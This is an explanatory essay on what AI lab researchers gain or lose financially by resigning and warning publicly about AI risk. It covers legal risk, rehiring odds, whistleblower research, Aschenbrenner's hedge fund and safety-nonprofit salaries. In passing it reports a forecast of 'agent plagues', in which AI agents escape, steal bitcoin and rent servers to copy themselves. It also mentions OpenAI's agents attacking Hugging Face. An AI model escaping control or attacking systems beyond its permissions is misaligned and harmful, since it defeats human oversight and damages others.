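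The researchers had criticised OpenAI openly and kept their jobs, at least for a time, which lends some support to the company's account. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of outside oversight at once and did not publish its evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, pointed out that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The firings are hard to judge for the same reason.

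On either account, talking privately to an outsider was more dangerous than posting an alarming opinion. If OpenAI's account is true, the researchers lost their jobs over how they handled information. If the researchers are right, the contact gave the company a pretext. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are." A former employee can't be fired, but may face the same uncertainty about what counts as confidential.

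In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in 2024 over an alleged leak to outside researchers. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he said that before firing him, OpenAI gave him an official warning for sharing a memo about the company's security with the board and questioned him about his team's loyalty.

Labs have also taken legal action. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking trade secrets as he prepared to join OpenAI. That dispute was about helping a competitor, a more typical reason for a trade-secret suit than a public warning. Later that year it emerged that OpenAI, in its own legal fight with Musk, had subpoenaed evidence from several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether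 Musk was behind its critics. Answering a subpoena takes time and lawyers, even though the recipient isn't being accused of anything. Researchers who leave a lab to work for such a nonprofit could have to hand over their messages even if they haven't broken any contract.

None of these involved a lab suing a former employee for a general warning. The clearest example of a technology company enforcing a promise not to criticise it comes from a social media company. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published the memoir *Careless People* in March 2025. Meta, Facebook's parent company, took her to arbitration under her 2017 severance agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause. The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company.

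The arbitrator did not have to decide whether the book was true. The order did not bind her publisher, which kept selling the book, and it became a bestseller. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for every breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta said she had not had to pay any such fine so far. At that rate, ten breaches would cost $500,000, as much as the first instalment of Coxon's hypothetical grant.

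Unlike Coxon, Wynn-Williams had signed a non-disparagement clause in return for severance and published detailed stories about executives and internal decisions. The clause alone was enough for Meta to act quickly. A lab might act as quickly against a researcher who signed one on leaving, even over much less detailed criticism, if it were willing to accept the publicity.

### How large the risk is

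A general warning about AI carries very little legal risk for a researcher who is not bound by a non-disparagement clause. If the warning had a 1% chance of leading to a dispute that would cost $300,000 to defend, the expected cost would be $3,000. By comparison, the hypothetical Coxon would have secured $500,000 in stock by waiting two months. The probability and the defense cost are both guesses, but the expected legal cost would have to be more than 160 times higher to match the stock.

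A non-disparagement clause adds considerable financial risk to speaking out, especially if the employer can take back vested stock for a breach. Under OpenAI's old terms, a former employee with $2 million in units and a 10% chance of losing them would have faced an expected loss of $200,000 for criticising the company once. OpenAI has promised not to take back vested units, but someone leaving another lab, or still bound by a mutual clause, may still face legal risk, depending on what they signed.

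Disclosing internal facts is riskier, with or without such a clause, because confidentiality terms and trade-secret law also apply. If a researcher published the design of an unreleased model, a lawsuit would be likely and the damages could exceed everything they own. Revealing that a company skipped a safety test would do less damage to its business and be harder for the company to punish publicly, though it could still breach a confidentiality agreement. With a 20% chance of a dispute costing $1 million in damages and fees, the expected cost would again be $200,000.

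A researcher could lower the legal risk by taking the same facts to a regulator instead of the press. The public might then never hear the warning or learn what the researcher risked by giving it.

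## Can a researcher who has warned in public still prosper in the AI industry?

Public warnings have not ended the careers of the best-known researchers who left AI companies over safety. Some moved straight to a rival lab, and others raised money from investors. However, the people who became richest said little in public when they left.

### How demand for researchers changes the cost of leaving

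Labs compete for the few people who know how to train the most capable models. Anthropic's staff grew by an average of more than 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, though many of the people added were not researchers. A few top researchers have received very large offers. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were.

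This demand makes resigning safer for a researcher who is willing to work at another lab. Suppose she earns $1.2 million a year, including $1 million in stock, the same rate as in Coxon's hypothetical grant. She would lose $600,000 in pay if finding a similar job took six months, but only $100,000 if it took one month.

Strong demand for researchers also makes resigning more expensive for one who wants to leave the industry. If she moves from a job that pays $1.2 million a year to one that pays $200,000, she gives up $1 million a year. If weak demand had held her lab pay down to $400,000, she would give up only $200,000 a year. Assuming that pay doesn't change, she gives up $1 million in total if she goes back after a year and $10 million if she stays away for ten. Nobody knows on the day she resigns how long she will stay away, so any figure for what she has given up includes a guess.

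How much a researcher loses by speaking out depends on how much the warning lowers her chances of a job offer. If five labs are hiring and each independently has a 40% chance of making her an offer, she has a 92% chance of getting at least one. If a warning halved her chances at every lab, she would still have a 67% chance. Suppose a lab job is worth $4 million more to her over four years than her best alternative. The drop of 25 percentage points would cost her about $1 million on average, far more than the $3,000 of legal risk estimated earlier for a general warning.

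The example assumes that each lab decides independently. If they all object to the same post, her chances could fall much further.

### Where the researchers went

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Eleven days after that post, he announced that he was joining Anthropic, a rival, to continue the same work. At OpenAI he had co-led the superalignment team, which the company created in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far smarter than people.

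Leike had criticised one company and then joined Anthropic, a competitor that had built its reputation on being more careful, so his criticism may even have helped him. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $18 billion at the time. The size of his stock grant is not public, but stock from that time would have multiplied in value by the listing. He couldn't have counted on that rise, but he could expect to keep earning a frontier lab's pay, so he gave up much less than he would have by leaving the field.

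Coxon made the same move around May 2026, but without a public warning. He chose Anthropic because of its reputation for putting safety first, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). When he resigned again in September, he condemned both companies, which left no obvious rival for him to join.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei and his co-founders worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, and they quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars for their own company, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They issued no public warning when they left and explained the disagreement mostly in later interviews.

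A researcher can warn about AI in public and still prosper in the industry, at least when he owns part of the company. Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's seven founders, has often warned about AI since he left OpenAI. The founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion in total at the listing price, according to a Reuters calculation reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed at $91.88 on 27 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter and Still Finished September* (2026). At that price, the company was worth about $1.2 trillion, counting only the roughly 13 billion shares outstanding.

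Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also left without publicly warning about AI risks. He had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The next month he founded Safe Superintelligence, which was worth about $32 billion in July 2026 despite having no product, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026).

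That valuation may be out of date. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* (2026) dates it to April 2025, and the chip maker Nvidia has since invested what a source described as several billion dollars. The companies did not disclose the terms.

Other researchers left the labs altogether. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safety at Anthropic, resigned early in 2026 to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in peril. Reporter.gr, relaying The Wall Street Journal, mentioned his departure as a forerunner of Coxon's. Kokotajlo went into nonprofit work, and Coxon planned to do the same.

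In these cases, the people who gave the broadest warnings mostly left the industry, while those who quit quietly went on to build companies in it. The warnings did not necessarily lose anyone a job, since someone who thinks that nobody can safely build superintelligence has little reason to join a lab or start one.

### Do labs turn away people who have warned?

None of the researchers discussed here appears to have said publicly that a lab withheld an offer because of a warning. This is only weak evidence that labs don't do this. Rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason, and anyone still hoping for a job has reason to keep quiet. People who expected a warning to ruin their careers may never have given one.

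The reaction to Coxon suggests that at least some labs would tolerate his views. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, The Next Web reported. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Hindustan Times. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. It would be awkward for a lab to reject an applicant for an opinion its senior staff hold.

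Other companies might be less welcoming. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some advocates of faster AI development described the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to get regulation that favours the biggest companies, and an employer who believed that would be unlikely to hire Coxon.

Both supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejected the label because he had not revealed company secrets. Employers have good reason to fear such leaks, and a new employer could reasonably expect him to keep its secrets too, though it might worry about another viral resignation. It might also hesitate to hire someone who had quit after four months, even if he had never posted anything.

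At a Stanford event in November 2026, Coxon said he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. NDTV reported that he added, "Who knows? Maybe I'll go back." He didn't say that a lab had made him an offer. But Anthropic had been willing to give him different work. The Free Press Journal reported that he had arranged a move into safety research a week before he resigned.

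If Coxon goes back, he will have given up much less than his whole grant. If he had the hypothetical $4 million grant and returned to a lab on similar terms after six months away, he would have lost about $833,000 of stock, made up of $333,000 for the four months he worked and $500,000 for the six months he missed. He would also have lost half a year's salary, and his new grant would probably have its own cliff.

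Because he could return to the industry, he also had something to lose by speaking. If he privately thought in September that he might want another lab job, despite saying he was leaving, he risked more with his warning than it seemed. But he may not have considered going back until November, after two months away, in which case he did not knowingly take that risk when he posted.

### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

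The evidence is better for a related group, employees who exposed corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Each company had faced a shareholder lawsuit filed between 1996 and 2004. The economists collected about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the problem. In 27 cases, it was an employee.

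In 10 of the 27 cases, the employee stayed anonymous. (The paper's introduction gives this share as 45%, but its list of cases supports 37%.) In 14 (82%) of the other 17, the employee lost the job, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different duties. Some found it hard to start again. Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, moved to five towns in the next ten years. A lawyer for James Bingham, a former assistant treasurer at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again."

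A few whistleblowers received large rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. Alderson's case brought $70 million and two others brought $35 million each, though the money took five to ten years to arrive. The prospect of a reward seems to have encouraged employees to come forward. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that staff or outsiders revealed, compared with 14% in other industries.

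The sample has only seventeen cases, and Donald McLendon accounts for more than one of them. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined a much larger group, drawn from over 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits between 1994 and 2012, and found milder consequences. According to the whistleblowers' own filings, the company fired them in more than a third of cases and did not retaliate in 21%.

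They also traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site. The average person found a new job within about a year. For 52% it was as good as the old job or better, for 10% it was worse, and 21% became self-employed. About a third changed industry. Whistleblowers' incomes were afterwards 7.3% to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The expected reward of about $140,000 would cover the larger loss for more than 20 years.

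The true losses may be bigger. Each income figure is the median for the person's neighbourhood, so it would miss a pay cut that did not force the person to move. People who keep a profile on a networking site may also have done better than those who don't.

A general warning about AI should do less damage to a career than exposing a fraud. A fraud whistleblower accuses a particular employer of breaking the law and often supplies the evidence. In the 2009 study, the accused companies' share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation. Other employers can easily imagine the whistleblower doing the same to them. Coxon revealed nothing confidential, and Anthropic still completed the largest stock-market listing in history ten weeks after he quit. Unlike an AI researcher, a hospital accountant also can't usually choose between several rich companies that need his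 skills.

In other ways the AI researcher is worse off than a fraud whistleblower. No law pays him a share of the damage he prevents. Investigators can prove a fraud within a few years, which may restore the whistleblower's reputation, but a forecast of catastrophe by 2030 may stay unresolved until then, and it would not help the researcher's career if it came true.

People whose job is to inform the public gained more from exposing fraud than employees did. Dyck and colleagues followed 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud. Within a year, 18% had moved to a better job, compared with 10% of similar journalists at the same outlets. None had moved to a worse job, compared with 12% of the others. Half of the stock analysts who exposed a fraud already held a top ranking in their field, compared with about a tenth of the other analysts covering the same companies. Dyck and colleagues suggested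 that an accusation may be credible only from someone who already has a reputation. Leike and Sutskever had established reputations when they left OpenAI, but few people had heard of Coxon.

A researcher who leaves to write or invest depends more on an audience than on his former employer, so his position is closer to that of a journalist or analyst. He may still struggle to make money from what he knows. Ted Beatty, a management trainee who exposed the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares and to sell his information to an investor, a law firm and a newspaper. He got one small consulting contract and could not find another job.

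### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner did far better than Beatty, but he did not choose to give up his job. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over the alleged leak to outside researchers. He said he had only shared a brainstorming document on safety with three of them, which he described as normal practice. In his view, the real reason was a memo in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that the memo led to his firing (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). Even if it did, he gave that warning inside the company, not in public.

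Two months later he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. He argued that AI would soon match people and then far surpass them, that the labs were failing to protect their secrets, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He also pointed out that people who saw this early could profit. He compared the situation to the first weeks of COVID, when few understood what was coming: "All I could do is buy masks and short the market."

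Aschenbrenner unveiled a hedge fund with the same name at about the same time. A hedge fund is a private investment fund that can borrow money and bet on prices falling as well as rising. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Aschenbrenner had never worked as a professional investor, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026).

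Aschenbrenner's investor letter of November 2026 puts the fund's starting size at just over $100 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), though the press has often reported about $225 million. The fund had a little over $4 billion by the start of 2026, then grew almost tenfold in six months. About 90% of that increase came from profits and the rest from new money. Its reported peak was $45 billion, according to Singh's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026).

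In July 2026 the fund nearly collapsed. For every $100 of its own money, it had about $160 in shares it expected to rise and $100 in bets against other shares. Its memory-chip shares fell by more than half, while the software shares it had bet against rose. The banks that had lent to it demanded more cash, and on 30 July the fund sold about $16 billion of shares in a single trade to Citadel, a larger rival. It lost 67% that month. Days before the sale, Aschenbrenner had reported a 439% gain for the first half of the year and invited investors to add money by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

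Even so, investors who had been in the fund since January were still ahead. IBTimes UK calculated that $100 invested at the start of the year would have grown to $539 by the end of June and fallen to about $189 by the end of September. But $100 invested at the end of June would have shrunk to $35 by then. The fund's assets fell to around $10 billion, mostly in private companies.

The fund's reported returns stop in September, so its autumn performance is unclear. Its largest disclosed shareholding at the end of that month was in SharonAI, which rents out computing power. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, though the fund may have sold by then. The fund had also kept a stake in Anthropic through the July sale. By November, Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch and a return to trading with borrowed money, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

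Most of the fund's $45 billion belonged to other investors, so headlines about a young man with $45 billion confuse the fund's assets with his own wealth. He benefits through his own investment in the fund and the fees it charges. His spokesperson told Goldman in 2025 that almost all of his net worth was in the fund, but did not say how much that was.

Aschenbrenner has probably gained financially from leaving, despite his fund's July losses. Hedge funds commonly keep a fifth of their profits as a fee. If his fund does, its fee on the profits from the $4 billion it held in January would have been about $4.4 billion at the end of June but only about $0.9 billion at the end of September. The fund's terms are not public, and he would have to share any fee with his staff. But even a small part of the lower figure would be far more than the roughly $1 million a year in stock that Andrew Ho seems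 to have earned as a researcher at OpenAI.

His essay was both a warning and an investment case, and both rested on the same forecast. If machines are about to surpass people, governments should be worried and shares in chip makers are probably underpriced. The prediction of rapid progress helped the fund, so it deserves no extra credence as a claim against his interest. The call for better security made little difference to the fund either way. A call to slow down would have hurt it, but he argued for staying ahead of China instead.

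Some AI safety researchers felt betrayed and told Goldman that he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. Several former colleagues suspected that he had started planning the fund while still at OpenAI, because it appeared so soon after he left. That would make the essay look more like marketing, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

His friend and former roommate Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, more kindly described Aschenbrenner's approach as "literally putting my money where my mouth is." Aschenbrenner keeps nearly all his wealth in a fund built on a forecast, so he probably believes it. But he is betting that AI will be powerful and profitable, which he could believe even if he thought it perfectly safe.

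Aschenbrenner also gains if other investors come to agree with him. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, reports that SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50% after his November letter circulated. It also reports that Anthropic was one of the fund's largest bets and that Aschenbrenner's wife is Amodei's chief of staff.

The letter describes profits but also dangers such as "agent plagues", in which AI agents escape, steal bitcoin and rent servers to copy themselves, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming*. Funds routinely tell investors about risks, so this does him little harm. The letter also predicts that Anthropic's revenue could reach an annual rate of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions. By his own numbers,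 strict regulation would cut the revenue of one of his biggest investments by about two-thirds. Campaigning for the kind of slowdown that Coxon wants would therefore go against his financial interest much more clearly than the essay did.

### Does a warning help a founder raise money?

The essay almost certainly helped Aschenbrenner raise money, because he had no investment record to show. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who put in his own money and now advises the fund, told Goldman he found the essay "provocative". Aschenbrenner can usefully be compared with founders who did not warn, or who left quietly and talked about safety later.

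Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave no public warning about AI risk when she left in 2024, and her company, Thinking Machines Lab, raised $2 billion the following summer. The founders of the French lab Mistral, who came from Google DeepMind and Meta, also gave no such warning, and they raised €105 million within weeks of starting the company in 2023.

| Founders | Public warning on leaving | Role of safety in the new venture | Early funding |
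|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, Anthropic | No | Central | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | No | Central | $1 billion |
| Murati, Thinking Machines Lab | No | Secondary | $2 billion |
| Mistral's founders | No | Minor | €105 million |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | Yes, in the essay | Minor | Just over $100 million |

The largest early sums went to OpenAI's former chief scientist and its former technology chief, neither of whom had warned in public. Investors seem to have paid mainly for technical reputation. Safe Superintelligence, the former chief scientist's startup, had only about 20 employees when it raised a further $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, up from $5 billion the previous September, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. It has now raised $7 billion in total,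 according to PitchBook figures in 24tv.ua's *Nvidia інвестує мільярди в стартап Іллі Суцкевера, який створює "безпечний" надрозумний ШІ*.

Five ventures are too few to measure the effect of a warning, and they differ in other ways. A hedge fund can start with much less money than a company that has to train models, and investors were more willing to provide huge sums in 2024 than in 2021. The comparison also leaves out anyone who warned and then failed to raise money, since such a founder may never have announced a company.

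A founder's prospects probably depend more on what he warns about than on whether he warns at all. Investors can profit from the message that AI will soon be immensely powerful and needs careful builders. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both raised billions of dollars on versions of that message, and Aschenbrenner told investors in his essay which industries would benefit. None of these founders asked the industry to stop when they left their previous employers. A founder who had asked for that would have to explain to investors why his own lab should go ahead.

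## What do books, speeches and safety organisations pay?

Most researchers who leave a lab and warn about AI don't start a company or a fund, but they can still hope for a book contract, speaking fees or a job at a safety organisation. Book and speaking income bears most directly on whether warnings run against a researcher's interest, because a researcher who resigns quietly gets none of it. Researchers who leave quietly can also get jobs at safety organisations.

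### Books and speeches

No former researcher at a frontier lab seems to have disclosed what they earned from a book or speech about the dangers of AI. Some of the best-known long warnings were free to read online, including Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI systems wipe out humanity.

The closest case is that of an executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind. He left Google in 2022 and published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the risks of AI and synthetic biology, in 2023. By then he was running his own AI company, so he had little need for the book to replace a salary. The size of his advance is not public.

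Publishers compete for books about AI. In April 2025 Farrar, Straus and Giroux bought *The AGI Chronicles*, by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, at auction, and publishers in five European countries also bought rights, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). The American publisher promised an insider's account, although Roose is a journalist. Coxon could presumably sell a book too, given his audience, but his confidentiality agreements would limit what he could reveal as an insider.

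Suppose the hypothetical Coxon got a book advance of $500,000. A literary agent usually takes 15 percent, and publishers pay in instalments, so he would receive $425,000 before tax over about two years. That is most of the $500,000 in stock he could have secured by waiting two months. But he could not have counted on a book deal when he posted. If he put his chance of getting one at one in twenty, the prospect was worth about $21,000 to him that day.

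Frances Haugen's case is better documented. She joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019, left in May 2021 after weeks of copying internal documents, and leaked them to the press. In October she told a Senate committee that the company put profit before safety. Little, Brown then acquired her memoir on undisclosed terms, according to Fox Business' *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen lands book deal* (2021). The book, *The Power of One*, was out by the time she discussed it on WBUR (2023), about two years after she left Facebook.

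The speakers' agency Gotham Artists lists a fee of $20,000 to $30,000 on its page *Frances Haugen Speaker Profile*. Clients may pay less than this asking price, the agency normally keeps a share, and the page doesn't show how many bookings she gets. Even at $25,000 a speech with no commission, she would need to give 40 speeches a year to match the $1 million a year in stock that Andrew Ho seems to have earned at OpenAI.

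Haugen had received none of this money when she took her biggest risks. In the autumn of 2021 she told The New York Times that she was financially fine because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. CryptoPotato's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Says She Bought Crypto at the Right Time* cites that interview and a Politico report that she used money from nonprofits only for travel and related expenses. Pierre Omidyar, the co-founder of eBay, reportedly gave $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that supported her. The donation made her disclosures easier, but the income went to the organisation.

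A departing AI researcher probably couldn't expect to earn much more than Haugen, because she had thousands of pages that nobody outside Facebook had seen. Coxon revealed no secrets. Gizmodo considered his news old and was baffled by the size of the reaction, and it compared his outlook with that of a new book by the journalist Robert Wright. Anyone can write a general warning, so a former researcher who wants to sell one competes with professional authors. A researcher who has a story to tell may have signed away the right to promote it, as Sarah Wynn-Williams had when she published her memoir of Facebook.

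### Attention that brought no visible pay

Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026, and the press often mentions both as forerunners of Coxon. Neither is known to have made any money from resigning.

After two years as a researcher at OpenAI, Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about advertising. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and beliefs about God because they thought they were talking to a program with no ulterior motive. Advertising built on that archive, she warned, could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. Newspapers usually pay outside contributors little for such an essay, and she could have earned far more by staying at OpenAI for another month.

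Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a resignation letter that spread because of one line, "the world is in peril". The letter was vague about Anthropic, as CNN noted. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions there, but he gave no example, and he counted AI as only one of several connected crises. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards. It seems unlikely that he hoped to make money from his warning, since he left to write and to study poetry, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

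Hitzig and Sharma both appear to have given something up by resigning, but their resignations lend little support to the claim that AI may kill everyone. Hitzig made a specific criticism of one company's business model, and whatever she lost is a reason to think she meant it. Her loss has no bearing on extinction, which was not her topic. Sharma gave up a senior job, but his letter leaves readers unsure what he was warning about, so it is hard to say which belief his sacrifice supports. Journalists who add the two to a growing list of researchers warning about AI make those researchers seem more united than they are.

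Coxon's interviews probably brought him no fees either, since American news organisations generally don't pay the people they interview. The attention may still have benefited him, because it can lead to a book, a job or a donor months later, when few people would connect the money with the original post. An audience is also valuable to people who want to change policy, even if it never earns them money. Hitzig wanted to stop a kind of advertising, so she probably cared more about who read her essay than about the fee.

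### What safety organisations pay

Salaries at safety organisations are easier to find. Most American nonprofits have to file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which lists the pay of their officers and best-paid staff. Job advertisements give the pay for some other roles.

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Its first return, for 2024, is on Siviq, a site that republishes such filings. The return is inconsistent on pay, listing $0 for each of the five officers but a total of $154,439 in compensation for officers and key employees. Even if Kokotajlo received all of that, it would be under a sixth of the roughly $1 million a year in stock he earned at OpenAI, judging by his $2 million in equity after two years there. The group was founded during 2024 and *AI 2027* came later, so his pay may well have risen since. A more recent advertisement, in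 80,000 Hours' *AI Futures Project*, offers a policy researcher with five to nine years' experience a base salary of $150,000 to $200,000.

METR, which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, pays somewhat more. Its founder, former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, received $248,374 in 2024, with $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from a related organisation, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Her staff earned similar amounts. The best-paid person listed, a member of the technical staff, received about $268,000 from the two organisations together.

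Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither the labs nor the world was ready. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants independent auditors to inspect the labs. His pay there is not yet public. AVERI had reportedly raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target by its launch, to cover 14 staff for two years. The target is about $464,000 per person per year, but that includes other expenses such as offices, travel and computing as well as salaries.

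Pay varies widely at larger and older groups. The Center for AI Safety paid its executive director $321,000 in 2024 and a research engineer $192,000, according to Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, is near the top of the range. A tax return on ProPublica shows $466,686 for its executive director, while its president, Max Tegmark, received $409,755 from a related organisation. Pay starts lower at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which advertised research posts in 2025 at $60,000 to $220,000, according to On Think Tanks' *Researchers / Senior Researchers*. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, offers senior research fellows $120,000 to $154,000.

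The table compares some of these figures with the pay assumed earlier for a lab researcher, $1.2 million a year, including $1 million in stock.

| Organisation and role | Yearly pay | Gap to $1.2 million at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, executive director | $467,000 | $733,000 |
| Center for AI Safety, executive director | $321,000 | $879,000 |
| METR, founder | $248,000 | $952,000 |
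| Center for AI Safety, research engineer | $192,000 | $1,008,000 |
| AI Futures Project, policy researcher (advertised) | $150,000 to $200,000 | $1,000,000 to $1,050,000 |
| Institute for Law & AI, senior research fellow (advertised) | $120,000 to $154,000 | $1,046,000 to $1,080,000 |

These figures imply a pay cut of 60 to 90 percent for a researcher who moves from a lab to a safety organisation. The comparison is rough because most of the nonprofit figures date from 2024 and the lab figure rests on one man's estimate of his own shares. Policy staff at a lab may earn less than the people who train models, though Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, accumulated about $1 million a year in stock.

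For someone like Barnes, the gap between lab and nonprofit pay comes entirely from stock. The assumed lab package includes only $200,000 in cash, less than the $248,000 she received from METR and the related organisation together. If the lab's shares became worthless, she would have been better off where she was, but if they tripled in value, the gap would grow from about $950,000 to almost $3 million a year. Someone who leaves a lab for a nonprofit therefore gives up an uncertain fortune for a steady income. The sacrifice is large on average, but it is easier to bear than the average suggests, because $250,000 a year is enough to live well on even in San Francisco.

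Reports about funding tend to mention the grants, which are much larger than anyone's pay. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on wages for the whole staff. It saved the rest of its income for later. It paid Barnes $172,737 directly, a little over 1 percent of its income. Because METR is a charity, the law also stops her from paying the surplus to herself, and she has no shares to sell if it becomes famous. A researcher who founds a company or a hedge fund instead has a claim on its growth.

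A grant also secures a founder's job for a few years and lets him hire people, choose his own projects and speak to governments as the head of an institution. A person who cared more about influence than money might prefer these rewards to a lab's stock, but a researcher could get them without having warned anyone. Barnes left OpenAI quietly, and most of METR's staff never worked at a lab.

### Where the money comes from

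Safety organisations sell very little. Donations made up 99.7 percent of METR's revenue in 2024, and METR states that it accepts no payment for the model evaluations it does with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Futures Project earned $2,400 that year from a scenario workshop and received $757,571 in gifts and grants.

The biggest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It expects to give $2 billion in 2026 to causes including AI, global health and animal welfare. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI later asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion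 philanthropy boom*, that work like Redwood's clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

Berger also projected how much AI wealth could add to American giving. He used an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners spent 10 percent of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded to "$40-ish billion" and compared to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. The $37 billion would be about 6 percent of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

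Stan (2026) stressed in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the projection covers all causes and is not a commitment by anyone. Anthropic has gone public since Berger spoke, but OpenAI has not. Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. A 5 percent share would be $1.85 billion a year, nearly as much as Coefficient now spends in total.

Much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety. Fortune reported that a campaign by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised $2.3 million for farm animals, partly through informal dinners for AI company staff. In July, Coefficient itself increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell recommends charities that help the world's poorest people. KSL reported that charities working on extreme poverty or wild animal welfare are also preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff.

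Those staff have strong reasons to give. If Anthropic matches their gifts of stock one for one, a gift of $100,000 brings a charity $200,000. The company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Its seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity. That pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share and about $131 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. It would be worth $56 billion if the shares fell to half the listing price.

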